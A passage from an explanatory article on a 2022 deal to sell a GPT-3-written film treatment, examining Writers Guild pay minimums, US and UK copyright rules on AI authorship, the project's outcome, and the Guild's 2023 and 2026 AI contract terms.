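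That removes one possible rival claim to the script, but it doesn't give the copyright to anybody else. A novelist owns her novel because she made up the words, and Word only stored them. The lawyers needed GPT-3 to be only a word processor too, but Camargo-Molina didn't really see it that way. He said he sometimes thought of it as the word processor they were using, but mostly as "90% my collaborator" and 10% autocomplete on steroids.

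### What the producer had to pay

The deal ran in stages, and the producer could stop after the treatment. The Writers Guild of America's *Schedule of Minimums* (2021) lists the minimum fees under the basic agreement and the rules for paying them. A company can't make payment depend on whether it approves of the "literary material", the agreement's term for written work such as a treatment or screenplay, or withhold payment until it has found financing for the film. It should try to pay within 48 hours of delivery and must pay within seven days. Under these rules, if GPT-3 had written ten terrible pages, the producer could have declined to order a first draft but would still have owed the whole fee for the treatment.

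The actual fee is not public, but if it was the Guild minimum, as Follows said, the Guild's rates give a fair idea of its size. For an original screenplay, from 2 May 2022 to 1 May 2023, they were:

| Stage delivered | Film costing under $5 million | Film costing $5 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | $36,796 | $60,932 |
| First draft | $31,979 | $60,932 |
| Final draft | $12,445 | $30,597 |
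| Total | $81,220 | $152,461 |

If the two men signed before 2 May 2022, the figures would be about 2% lower. The writer gets part of the money at the start of the work, either a tenth of the first fee or a flat $6,135, whichever is greater. The flat sum is greater in both columns.

Follows told the reader who wanted the finished screenplay that the first half of the money went on the treatment, and these rates fit that. The treatment accounts for 45% of the total in the cheaper column and 40% in the other, or about half in both if the deal went only as far as a first draft.

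An employer pays contributions on top of the fee. From May 2022, these were 11.25% for the pension plan, 11.5% for the health fund and 0.5% for parental leave. Including these, a minimum-rate treatment would have cost the producer about $45,000 for a low-budget film or $75,000 for a bigger one. In television, the Guild lets a team of two split a single minimum. If the same applied here, each man would have earned $18,398 for a low-budget treatment.

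Neither Follows nor Camargo-Molina belonged to the Guild, but a signatory has to give non-members the same terms when it hires them. Newcomers have less protection when they sell an existing script, because the minimums then cover only a "professional writer", as the agreement defines the term, or someone who has negotiated the right to be treated as one. If they had run their program first and then looked for a buyer, they might have had no right to the minimum.

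August understood that the producer was a signatory. If he was wrong, the Guild terms were a private promise that the two men would have had to enforce themselves.

### "Technically"

Follows wrote in his post that he and Camargo-Molina were "technically" not even co-writing the screenplay, because no human gave it any explicit creative input, but he said on the podcast that they were "technically" the writers.

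Both statements can be true for some purposes. A company can agree to treat anyone as the writer for pay and screen credit. The producer evidently knew how the two men meant to produce the script, so there is no sign that they misled anyone. But people can't create a copyright by agreeing that one exists, and the two men could assign to the producer only the rights they had.

A producer who owns the copyright in a script can stop other people from filming it. Distributors and investors also usually want to see that the producer has acquired the rights from everyone who wrote it. In this case the paperwork would show the rights coming from two men who had said publicly that they wrote none of the script.

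### What the producer would own in the United States

American copyright law protects only work that a person created. This human authorship rule was already in force when the two men made their deal. In February 2022 the Copyright Office's review board refused to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* because a machine had made it "without any creative contribution from a human actor". Follows's account of the screenplay closely matches that description.

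In March 2023, a few months after the announcement, the U.S. Copyright Office explained how it would apply the human authorship rule to the new AI systems. Its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) compares prompts to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. If somebody asks a program for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, she can expect a recognisable poem on that subject, but the program will determine the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The Office therefore considers the poem to have no human author.

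Follows and Camargo-Molina specified even less. Their instructions named no subject, genre or style, so GPT-3 supplied those too. The Office accepts that a prompt can be creative enough to be copyrighted, and the two men's code might also qualify. But copyright in the code would not by itself give them any rights in the story.

Giving notes wouldn't have changed this. The Office decided that users who ask an AI to revise its text gain influence over the result, but that the AI still determines how to carry out the request. GPT-3 also wrote the notes in this project.

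Selecting and editing AI material can make part of a work copyrightable, because the Office protects what a person adds. In February 2023 it ruled on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel whose author wrote the text and made the pictures with the image generator Midjourney. She kept the copyright in the text and in her selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not in the pictures themselves. By the same logic, a writer who reordered GPT-3's scenes and rewrote half the dialogue could claim the new lines and, if it was creative enough, the new order. Follows and Camargo-Molina had promised not to reorder the scenes or rewrite the dialogue.

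The guidance also makes it hard to keep claiming that no AI was involved. Anyone who registers a work has to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from the claim, unless the amount is trivial. If the producer registered the screenplay as written entirely by two humans, the Office could cancel the registration. A court could also disregard the registration in a lawsuit if the producer had knowingly given false information that affected the decision to register the work.

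After receiving more than 10,000 public comments, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output. It based this conclusion on the technology then generally available, so the answer could change if people get tools they can steer more precisely.

The U.S. Copyright Office relied partly on older disputes about commissioned work. In one, a charity had the idea for a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions. The courts treated the suggestions as ideas, which copyright doesn't cover, and considered the sculptor an author. In another, a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and print a collection of maps. He was the author because the printer had only carried out his instructions, without changing the substance of what he wanted to express.

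A prompt chain is much more like the sculpture. The Office mentions chaining only in a footnote, as a more complex way of prompting, but each step in the two men's program gave GPT-3 a task and left the execution to the model. The Office also observed that AI systems may add elements the user didn't specify and omit some the user did. GPT-3 had done both with Reynolds's baker, adding an allergy to flour and dropping his allergy to the woman he loved.

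The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the Office also rejected the argument that repeated prompting makes someone an author, because the Supreme Court has held that effort alone doesn't earn a copyright. This is awkward for the producer, because any adjustments the two men made to their program weaken their claim of "no human input" but would do little for the copyright. Rewording an instruction until GPT-3 produces a better story is still prompting. Picking the best of several complete treatments would be selection, but probably too little of it, since the Office has in mind a person who creatively puts pieces of material together.

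### Thaler and Allen

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, submitted the image that the review board refused in 2022 and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. He sued the Office and lost. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the author of a work must be a human being. Thaler asked the Supreme Court to take the case. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that the government urged the justices not to, and they declined on 2 March 2026. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) notes that they gave no reasons, so the appeals court's ruling stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it.

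When an employee writes something as part of the job, American law treats the employer as the author. Thaler also argued that he could own the machine's picture in the same way. According to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Holds That Human Authorship Is Required*, the district court rejected this in 2023 because, even if he was the machine's employer, there was no copyright to pass to him. The appeals court rejected the argument too. If GPT-3 was the screenplay's only author, then Follows and Camargo-Molina had no copyright in it either, and neither did anyone who bought the rights from them.

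Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, since he had built the machine and used it. This argument is closer to what the lawyers arranged for Follows and Camargo-Molina, who had at least built the prompt chain. The appeals court didn't rule on it because Thaler had given it up earlier. *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules*, a note by the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman, calls this the crucial question the case left open.

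Jason Allen is now asking a court in Colorado to answer a version of it. He won first prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with a picture he made in Midjourney using more than 600 prompts, and the Office refused to register it. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*, Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on an 1884 Supreme Court ruling that a photographer could be an author. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) shows that he was still waiting for a decision in July 2026.

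A win for Allen might not help the producer much, because Follows and Camargo-Molina deliberately had no particular result in mind. The photographer in the 1884 case had posed his subject, chosen the costume and arranged the drapery, and Allen refined his picture through hundreds of versions. Both could say that the finished image matched something they had wanted.

So if their public description is accurate, the producer probably owns no American copyright in the text of the treatment or of any screenplay that followed. But almost nobody else has seen the document, and the two writers have agreed not to show it to anyone. While the script stays secret, this protects the producer nearly as well as copyright would, because people can't copy a script they can't read. Once a film came out, it would have its own copyright, because actors, camera operators and editors put plenty of human work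 into it, but another company could probably take the plot and the dialogue and shoot its own version.

The experiment's rules barred anyone from rewriting the script, at least for the version the two men delivered. Hiring someone to rewrite it would otherwise be the obvious precaution, since the producer would get a copyright in whatever that person changed. Any line that one of the two men had improved would also have strengthened the producer's claim, but it would have spoiled the experiment.

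### The same script in Britain

British law might give the producer a better answer. Since 1988 it has protected literary works that a computer generates without a human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, the author is whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating the work. The minister who introduced the bill called it the first copyright law anywhere that tried to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. The UK Government believes that when somebody uses a general-purpose AI, the person who typed the prompt will usually count as the author.

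Follows and Camargo-Molina fit section 9(3) almost exactly. They had written the program, set it running and, by their own account, contributed nothing else. In the United States, that same description would probably leave the producer without the copyright.

The section may contradict itself, though. It covers only original works, and British courts now call a work original if it is its author's own intellectual creation and shows a personal touch. It is hard to see how a work without a human author could pass that test. The government thinks a court would be unlikely to find that the section never applies, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect, but admits that no case has settled what would make a machine-written work original.

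The protection may not last. In March 2026 the government proposed removing it, having found little evidence that anybody used it. In an online survey, 78% of those who answered the relevant questions opposed keeping it. The government hasn't removed it yet because it wants to keep monitoring how people use it first. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) describes removal as likely but deferred. Scripts that a person writes with AI help would keep their copyright, and so would films, which have separate protection in Britain whoever or whatever wrote them.

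India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have rules similar to section 9(3). China has no such rule, but a court there has protected an AI-generated image because the user determined some of its details through prompts. A producer selling the film around the world could therefore own the script in some countries and not in others.

### Residuals and the "operator"

Reynolds also asked who would own what an AI wrote. He expected studios to claim all of it, along with anything derived from it, though American copyright law makes that harder than he assumed. He worried about residuals too, because a studio that credits an AI has no writer to pay. He thought this would save a studio millions of dollars over the life of a film.

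A film would have to be very successful for a studio to save much by avoiding residuals. Under the 2020 agreement, the credited writers share a residual of 1.2% of what the distributor takes in from television and streaming, and they get none from the cinema release. The residual on $10 million of receipts is $120,000, so a studio would need about $83 million from those markets to save $1 million.

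Crediting a machine with the whole script looks like a poor bargain for a studio. The studio keeps the 1.2%, but in the United States it probably gives up the copyright, and with it the right to stop other companies from using the script.

Reynolds had a more plausible fear, that studios would generate a script and then hire him to polish it. He imagined the credit as "Original story by AI, rewrites by me", and said he would rewrite anyone, man or machine, if it got him a job. In 2022 the Guild minimum for polishing a screenplay was $13,332 on a low-budget film, compared with $81,220 for writing an original one from treatment to final draft. On a bigger film, the minimums were $20,312 and $152,461. The studio would save most of the writing fee and still have some human authorship to register, though only in the lines the writer had changed. Reynolds also thought he would have to contribute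 about half of the script to earn any residuals, and a writer hired for a polish is unlikely to contribute that much.

Follows saw another way for studios to avoid the Guild's terms. He and Camargo-Molina had been hired as writers because their project was an experiment and nobody had thought about the alternatives. Next time, he said, a studio could hire someone for the same job but tell them, "You are being hired as a computer technician, and you will operate this machine". He compared this to a story about Tesla cars switching off self-driving a second before a crash, so that the crash counts as the driver's.

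Copyright law gives a studio little reason to resist this temptation. If prompts alone don't make anyone an author, a studio loses nothing by calling the person who types them a technician. It would want a human writer to edit the script, but it could hire that person separately and for less.

Follows wanted writers to get the studios to agree, before there was serious money in it, that anyone operating an AI counts as "a writer in a room". He didn't want a ban. He feared the Guild would act as he thought unions generally do, letting the studios work something out, waiting a few rounds of bargaining, and then complaining and striking. Camargo-Molina thought all writers should start using AI as soon as possible, so that those who used it would never become a separate group. The Guild moved faster than Follows feared. Its agreement the following year, reproduced in the Los Angeles Times' *Memorandum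 of Agreement for the 2023 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2023), has a section on AI.

His rule would have closed the loophole he described by giving an operator the minimum fee, the pension contributions and a claim to residuals, whatever the job title. It wouldn't have made the operator an author under American law, because the Guild and the studios can decide who gets paid but not who owns a copyright. It would also have done little about Reynolds's worry that there would be less work, because one operator might still replace several writers.

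The rule would be hardest to apply to a program like the one Follows and Camargo-Molina had built, which needs no further instructions between being started and finishing the script. A studio that owned such a program could have an assistant start it, and it would be difficult to argue that the assistant should earn $81,220 for that. The people who wrote the program would have a better claim, but they might have written it years earlier, for a software company, and without any particular film in mind.

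## What became of the project

The contract let the producer stop after the treatment, and neither Follows nor Camargo-Molina seems to have said in writing whether that happened. The last stage they described in any detail was the treatment, which they were three or four weeks into when they made their episode with Dave Reynolds. In the first episode, Follows told another guest, the comedian Alice Fraser, that they weren't very far into the screenplay.

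There is a small hint that they got further. In the introduction to the episode on how language models work, Follows said that he and Camargo-Molina had interviewed researchers for months "while we were doing development of the AI script". The past tense suggests that they had finished the main work on the treatment by then, February 2023 at the latest. GPT-3 wrote quickly, so after several months they probably had ten pages they were willing to hand over.

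### The last episode

The podcast's fifth episode, "An Update Is Available", is the obvious source for what happened next. It came out on 16 May 2023, eleven weeks after the other four, and at 55 minutes it is the longest (Follows and Camargo-Molina, 2023). According to its description, the two men give an update on their exploration of AI-generated scripts, discuss recent news about AI and scriptwriting, and talk about the podcast's future. The recording may well explain what became of the project, but the description mentions neither the treatment nor the producer, and there is apparently no published transcript.

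The podcast stopped after five episodes. Follows and Camargo-Molina now describe it in the past tense, saying it "was a collaboration". Only about fifteen of the fifty or so people they had talked to appear in the series. "A fair few" writers had agreed to a session with GPT-3 without knowing beforehand what they would see, but Reynolds's is the only such session in the series.

Follows's Udemy biography is the only later trace of the deal. It mentions the deal in the present tense, which would be good evidence that the deal had survived if the biography were dated. But it also calls him the co-host of *Authored by AI*, which has released nothing since May 2023, so he may have written the biography around then and not updated it. It doesn't mention that the deal was for an AI-written script, though it is hard to think what other deal he could mean. It isn't evidence that the producer accepted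 the treatment or ordered a draft.

Follows later updated his original post with a video of the talk at the Future of Film summit. Two readers asked on the post how the experiment was going, and he doesn't seem to have answered either.

Many film projects are abandoned in development for reasons unrelated to the writing, and this one had more of those reasons than most, so its end does not mean the producer hated the treatment. American film writers went on strike two weeks before the last episode came out, which would probably have delayed a first draft if the producer was a signatory. Doubts about copyright were also growing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a script by GPT-3 was much harder to sell as a novelty.

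The contract may also have stopped the two men from discussing the producer's decision, although Follows spoke quite openly in 2022 about their progress. The lack of a second project isn't a bad sign either. When Reynolds warned that the Guild would hate them, Follows replied that they hadn't invented the technology and weren't "going to keep using it".

No film crediting Follows and Camargo-Molina for this script seems to have come out by late 2026. The contract made them the credited writers, so a finished film should carry their names unless someone else rewrote the script so heavily that they lost the credit.

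### The reader who wanted a PDF

In hindsight, one comment under the announcement seems more reasonable. Alex, the reader who wanted the finished screenplay as a PDF, had asked the two men to "spare us your journey". Follows answered that people would learn from the journey, that the later stages were optional, and that the producer owned the rights anyway.

The last reason is decisive, since Follows couldn't publish something he had signed away. The optional stages explain why he couldn't promise a screenplay, but they wouldn't have stopped him from posting a treatment if he had owned one. The argument about the journey is the weakest, because readers who want to learn from an experiment can't tell which parts of the method are worth copying without seeing the result.

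Follows could reply that a realistic test required secrecy. Anyone could have generated a script at home and posted it, but that wouldn't have shown whether a producer would pay for one. This is a fair defence of signing the deal, but it makes the method more important, because the two men were still free to share it. They shared surprisingly little. Alex would have learned more from ten bad script pages than from the first three episodes, which run for nearly two hours and are mostly about other people's films and research and a demonstration that broke the project's own rules.

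### Would anyone mind?

The podcast is more useful for learning what people thought of the idea. In the first episode, Follows and Camargo-Molina asked Fraser whether a script that touched on something in her own life, such as a bereavement, would mean less to her if an AI had written it. She didn't think so. She said people are very good at filling in gaps, which is why they see rabbits in clouds and find poetry in fridge magnets, and that if she saw beauty in a script, knowing where it came from wouldn't change that.

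Camargo-Molina had noticed something similar with one of Jacob Vaus's short films, which struck him as quirky and a little surreal. When he read the script slowly, looking for meaning as he would in a human artist's work, it seemed deeper and much less nonsensical, though he was careful to call this interpretation.

Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) reports that Americans are more likely to be uncomfortable than comfortable with AI in most parts of film and television production. This is compatible with Fraser's view, because she was imagining a script that had already moved her, while the people surveyed were judging an idea. A producer would still have to worry about the survey first, since discomfort could keep people from seeing the film at all. Reynolds expected the first completely AI-written script to get attention as a novelty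 and the next one to get an "Eh". He said that as a member of the audience he wouldn't care who wrote a good film, but that as a writer he obviously did.

Fraser wasn't worried about her own work. She said that part of what she sells is her point of view, which keeps changing as she responds to her audience and to other artists. She admitted that this might be arrogant. Her position is reasonable for a comedian whose audience knows her name, but screenwriters have less reason to feel reassured, since most people who love *Finding Nemo* couldn't name any of its writers.

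She advised the two men to bring in as many writers as possible and give them the new tools first, as if they were the first people to own a laptop. The men did this with Reynolds but couldn't do it with the script, because their rules kept writers out.

Vaus said his mother, Corrie Vaus, thought the project was morally wrong and couldn't see how it would end well. She had asked him why he was helping to make things that would "weed someone like you out". Follows thought it was sweet that she considered her son so influential. The two men then invited her onto the fourth episode, "Click Here If Scared", along with Jacob, the media scholar Pei-Sze Chow and the Dartmouth mathematician Dan Rockmore. The published description gives the episode's subject, how people feel about AI taking on creative work, but not what any of the four said about it.

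She asked why people who love making films would help to show that the industry could do without them, and her question deserves a better answer than a joke. Follows's defence to Reynolds, that he and Camargo-Molina had not invented GPT-3, doesn't answer it, because she wasn't accusing her son of inventing anything. Two film students with a YouTube channel can say that they make very little difference, but that is harder to say after selling a script to Hollywood.

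### What the researchers told them

The researchers in the third episode could explain how GPT-3 was trained, but not what it would be good at. Bob Fisher, a professor of computer vision at Edinburgh, called the technology "a little bit of black magic", meaning that it worked but nobody quite understood how. Sameer Singh doubted that anyone understood its strengths and weaknesses very well. OpenAI added to the uncertainty by keeping the weights and training data to itself. Follows and Camargo-Molina could not look up whether GPT-3 could write a film, so trying it was a sensible way to find out.

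Singh's group had tested GPT-3 on arithmetic. It got 80 or 90% of the answers right, but did much better with numbers that appeared often in its training data. Singh concluded that it was probably mixing memory with general rules, in proportions that varied from sum to sum. A fair test would therefore use sums it had never seen.

The same caution applies to jokes. Follows told Reynolds that he had expected humour to be the last thing an AI would manage, until GPT-3 came up with "Flour Power" unprompted. But bakeries were using that pun long before GPT-3, and the model had very likely read it many times. Putting it in the right place is some evidence of a sense of humour, though much weaker evidence than a joke nobody had made before.

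Ken Stanley, who had worked at OpenAI, was interested in whether such a model could produce anything really new. He said it could write a vast range of things, but its training data and the prompt still limited it, and people gradually came to sense those limits. He wondered whether a model trained only on art from before surrealism could have come up with a dripping clock. He thought a clever enough prompt might work, but that one could argue it would be far too hard.

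This was a bigger problem for Follows and Camargo-Molina than for most people who use a language model. A writer can usually put a strange idea into the prompt, as Reynolds did with his allergic baker, but under the project's rules, anything original in the script had to come from GPT-3 alone.

### The forecasts

Stanley also distrusted predictions from people outside AI. He said they tend to project science fiction ten years ahead and announce that every field, including film, will be transformed. He didn't claim to know how fast things would change. So far, Hollywood's behavior has supported his skepticism more than the technology's progress has. Luminate describes the big studios as slow and restrictive about using AI in production, partly because of copyright. The models improved enormously over the same years.

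Follows was more willing to guess. He told Reynolds in 2022 that in three or four years, five-year-olds would learn what he and Camargo-Molina were developing from the back of soap cartons. Taken loosely, his prediction came true years before 2026, because ChatGPT let anybody ask for a story, then criticism of it, then a rewrite, in ordinary English and without any Python. Much of the rest of what the two men had worked out was a way around GPT-3's small context window, a limit later models don't have.

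In his announcement, Follows also predicted that AI would soon go beyond being a set of tools and become "co-writers, collaborators and creative partners". The evidence on this is mixed. *Redefining roles* describes the writing of *RENO*, a project in a British research programme on creative technology. The team began by embracing AI as a creative driver but came to find it more valuable for specific jobs. That is the opposite of the shift Follows expected, though this is only one team and the models keep changing.

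His own work has moved the same way. His Udemy biography describes a passion for using AI "to help screenwriters", a different aim from producing a script that no human may alter. In *How AI tools are already changing the jobs of film professionals today*, Follows (2025) wrote that AI was already reshaping how films are written, sold and made, and that the biggest changes were perhaps still to come. He again used the word "tools" in the headline, though that is weak evidence of his views.

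He had also told Reynolds that writers' jobs were about to change as photographers' had, and that talent would start to matter more than living near Hollywood or knowing someone there. A survey of 254 writers in India by the talent agency Tulsea and the research firm Ormax Media offers some support for the first prediction. According to The Hollywood Reporter India's *Indian Screenwriters Sound a Distress Call as New Report Reveals Worsening Pay*, a majority see AI being used as a negotiating tool. An agency has its own interest in what writers earn, but the responses come from people doing the job, and they don't suggest that AI is freeing writers.

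The survey can't show whether AI is helping the people Follows had in mind, those who never had a chance to write films before. The Swiss director Peter Luisi got his ChatGPT-written feature made, but he had already won awards, according to EBU's *The Last Screenwriter* (2025). Follows compared AI to the screenwriting program Final Draft, which lets anyone write a screenplay but doesn't make it good.

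His boldest prediction, which he did not date, was that he had yet to see a task that writers could do and an AI would not eventually manage. August has since written that many researchers expect AI to produce Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement, by the end of 2027. He is sceptical, but admits this may be partly to protect his ego. If the researchers are right, Follows and Camargo-Molina had a workable idea about five years before a model could carry it out.

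## How the deal reached the Writers Guild, and the rules that followed

The Writers Guild learned of the project several months before Follows announced it. John August, who was on the Guild's negotiating committee, wrote in May 2023 about how AI had become an issue in the union's contract talks, and his account included the demonstration he saw in June 2022. He and Follows already knew each other from investigating whether a page of script lasts a minute on screen.

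The scenes were bad, but August had never seen anyone use such a tool for the work studios pay film and television writers to do. Then he was alarmed to hear that the producer was a Guild signatory. An amateur could do whatever he liked with a machine-written script, but a signatory had to fit it into a contract written on the assumption that writers were people. August wanted to know who would get the credit, who would be the writer of record and whether anyone could copyright the result.

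In early July he began asking Guild staff how the existing rules and definitions would apply to such a script. The western Guild then formed a board committee to study the question. The committee recommended a proposal on AI, which went into the "pattern of demands", the list of aims that the Guild takes into bargaining.

### How much the deal mattered

August had been thinking about AI for almost a year by then. In August 2021 a friend introduced him to Amit Gupta, who was starting a company called Sudowrite. Its product was a web page with a text box and buttons that rewrote or expanded whatever the user had typed. August found it primitive but almost magical, and he realised that a company willing to replace writers could build the same thing. His own small company, which makes screenwriting software, made a small investment in Sudowrite, but he says it never made any money from it. He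 credits both Sudowrite and his calls about the deal with putting AI on the Guild's "radar".

Henerson (2026) recalls in the Guild's magazine that the union and its members watched the release of ChatGPT with "grim anticipation". August says that some committee members thought the AI proposal might be too early when it first came up as an addition to the demands in November 2022, because ChatGPT had only just appeared. OpenAI released it at the very end of that month, so that conversation could have happened in November, but only in its last days.

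Other negotiators remember AI becoming an issue later. Queen Mary University of London's *AI and Screenwriting* quotes David Goodman, a co-chair of the negotiating committee, who placed the change in late winter and early spring 2023: "Suddenly it went from nobody talking about it to everyone talking about it." /Film's *Why The WGA Won't Budge On The Issue Of Robots Writing Screenplays* reports that Beau Willimon, a former president of the eastern Guild, said at a panel during the strike that AI had not been in the pattern of demands at first.

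These accounts can all be true. August describes the proposal as an addition, and a committee could have been studying AI while most of the negotiators were thinking about pay. But nobody else involved seems to have connected the Guild's proposal with Follows and Camargo-Molina, and August doesn't say that they caused it.

The Guild would almost certainly have raised AI in 2023 without Follows and Camargo-Molina, because its three-year contract was expiring just as ChatGPT became famous. The deal gave the union a head start of nearly five months and gave its staff a real case to think about. Sudowrite was mainly for prose fiction, which the basic agreement doesn't cover. Follows and Camargo-Molina had a producer, a contract and a model doing the writing, so anyone applying the agreement to them had to decide what counted as a writer. The committee's proposal was also about definitions. The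 July phone calls may have influenced that, though a union's lawyers would probably have started with definitions anyway.

### What the Guild asked for

The Guild proposed that AI-generated text count as neither literary material nor source material. Pay and credit depend on literary material. Source material is an earlier work that a script adapts, such as a novel, and a writer who adapts something gets a lesser credit than one who invents the story. In television, the writer of an adapted episode also used to receive a fixed residual about two-thirds the size of the one for an original, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. If AI-generated text could count as source material, a studio could generate a story and treat any writer it hired to script it as an adapter.

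August also wanted to keep writers' scripts out of AI systems. Somebody could feed in every screenplay by Nora Ephron, who wrote *When Harry Met Sally*, and ask for a new one in her voice. He called this the "Nora Ephron Problem".

The proposal would have let writers use AI, and some writers were unhappy about that. During the talks, Variety reported that the Guild would allow AI in screenwriting as long as writers kept the credit. No Film School pointed out that the story relied on three unnamed sources and suspected that somebody wanted to divide the writers before a possible strike. Variety was roughly right about the proposal, though, since a rule that AI text isn't literary material doesn't stop a writer from using it.

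Writers from the Trenches, in *Oh Fuck Robots*, wanted the contract to prohibit AI-aided scripts. They argued that signatories already couldn't commission work from writers outside the Guild, and that a machine paying nothing into the health and pension funds was another non-union writer. The 2022 deal doesn't fit that argument well, because a producer whom August believed to be a signatory had hired two non-members. Enforcing a ban would also have required a way to detect AI in a draft a writer prepared alone at home.

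### The studios' case

The studios rejected the proposal and, according to August, made no counter-offer. They said during the negotiations that the technology was new and that they weren't inclined to limit their ability to use it in future. August was negotiating against them, so his summary may not represent their argument fairly.

There were better arguments for it than he allowed. In early 2023 nobody knew which uses of AI would turn out to be valuable, and a studio that signed away a use might not get it back. The basic agreement doesn't bind technology companies or foreign producers, so these rivals might not face the same limits. Some people also thought that writers had the most to gain. Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) includes the argument that, with ChatGPT, working out a story could take a writer three minutes instead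 of two to twelve weeks, leaving more time for the fun of writing scenes.

That argument is weaker for writers than for studios. The weeks of story work are often unpaid, so a writer might be glad to lose them. But a treatment is also story work, and the Guild sets a minimum fee for it. If a treatment takes three minutes, a producer may wonder why he needs a writer for it. Adam Conover, another writer on strike, said he was worried about companies using a version that was "not in fact very good" to undermine working conditions, not about the technology.

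In response to the studios, August said three years was too long to wait. He compared AI to the internet, which the Guild had struck over in 2007, and argued that writers have to deal with a technology before it becomes entrenched.

The strike began on 2 May 2023 and lasted 148 days. According to DLA Piper (2023), the memorandum that ended it was dated 25 September, and writers could return to work on 27 September. AI was only one of the issues, along with pay, streaming residuals and the size of television writing staffs. The new Article 72, on generative AI, takes up about three pages of the memorandum, which is more than seventy pages long.

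### Article 72

The article, printed in full in WGA (2023), defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content, including written material, and gives ChatGPT as an example. The companies agree that AI is not a "writer" or a "professional writer" because it is not a person, so written material produced by AI is not literary material "under this or any prior MBA".

The next clause applies when a company gives a writer an unpublished AI text and tells the writer to base a script on it. The company has to disclose that AI produced the text. It can't treat the text as assigned material, meaning something the writer was given to work from, because that would lower the fee. It also can't treat the text as source material when deciding the credit, or use it to deny the writer separated rights, which cover reuse of an original story, such as remakes.

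In the article's example, a company gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The company must pay A at least the minimum for a whole screenplay, plus an extra sum due when there is no assigned material. If it then asks Writer B to rewrite A's version, it can pay B the ordinary rewrite fee, because a person has now written the script.

This deals with much of Dave Reynolds's fear of being hired to polish a machine's script. He would be Writer A, so he wouldn't have to share the credit with an AI, and the studio couldn't offer him a rewriter's fee. Since 2026, a "page-one" rewrite, which replaces all or nearly all of an existing script, has also had its own minimum, $57,500 for a high-budget film. Article 72 stops a studio from paying that rate to have an AI screenplay rewritten, which would otherwise save it money, since two drafts of an original script already cost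 at least $91,529 in 2022.

A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent and must follow its policies. The company can refuse, and one reason listed in the article is that AI might damage the copyright. A company can't make a writer use a program like ChatGPT to write literary material as a condition of employment, but it can require software that doesn't write, such as a plagiarism checker.

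John Rogers, a Guild board member, told LAist (*Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*) that every writer he knew loathed AI, but that the Guild was leaving room for uses nobody had thought of yet. The studios had also asked for flexibility, and the consent rule gives both sides some.

The rule on source material has a gap. The Guild told its members that AI-generated material would not be source material, in a summary reproduced in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023). But the contract excludes only AI-generated text that nobody has published or exploited before. It forbids a studio from publishing an AI novel to get around the rule. If a stranger publishes one and it sells well, however, a studio could perhaps buy the rights and hire a writer to adapt it on the usual terms for an adaptation.

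LRI Online's *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from a labour-relations consultancy, argued that the language protected the studios as much as the writers and wasn't necessarily a union victory. The first point is fair, because studios need human authors if they want American copyright in their scripts, and they gained an explicit right to turn AI down. But the Guild also seems to have gained something. In May the studios had refused even to negotiate about the definitions, and by September they had agreed to pay the full screenplay minimum to a writer rewriting an AI-generated script.

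The more serious weakness of Article 72 is that it protects writers' pay much better than their jobs. The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* describes a fear that studios would use AI to replace television writing staffs or cut them drastically. Article 72 stops a company from forcing its writers to use AI, but it doesn't require the company to hire as many of them as before. Another part of the 2023 agreement set minimum staffing for television, but feature films have no writing staffs for such a rule to protect.

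### Training, and the 2026 agreement

Article 72 doesn't settle whether AI may be trained on writers' scripts without permission. The Guild and the studios agree that the law is uncertain and reserve their rights, so writers can still argue that training requires permission, and the studios can still disagree.

In *Entering the Post-Strike Era* (August and Mazin, 2023), an episode of August's podcast on screenwriting, co-host Craig Mazin said that the Guild had "punted" this to the courts. He expected a tough case because the studios generally own the copyright in the scripts, so writers would be trying to stop the studios from using their own property. August thought separated rights might give writers a better argument. He also pointed out that the companies building the most important models, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, had not signed the agreement, so writers would sometimes be on the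 same side as the studios. In remarks to the Federal Trade Commission that autumn, August called the scraping of writers' work "theft, not fair use".

A new agreement replaced the 2023 one in 2026. In early April, NPR's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) said that the new agreement was expected to contain new rules on AI, such as licensing for training. WGA (2026), the memorandum of 4 April, keeps everything in Article 72 and adds only that a company must notify the Guild in writing if it licenses writers' material for training an AI system, and must meet the Guild to discuss the licence if asked.

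Even that duty applies only if the studio licenses the scripts to an outside company for money, the system is commercially available to the public, and the purpose of the training is to create new outputs. A studio that trains a model for its own use owes no notice under this clause, and neither does one that gives the scripts to a sister company. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Guild's page on its members' rights, describes the written notice as "including any remuneration for writers". The memorandum lists remuneration, "if any", only as a topic for the meeting. The writers can't veto the licence and have no guaranteed share of the fee.

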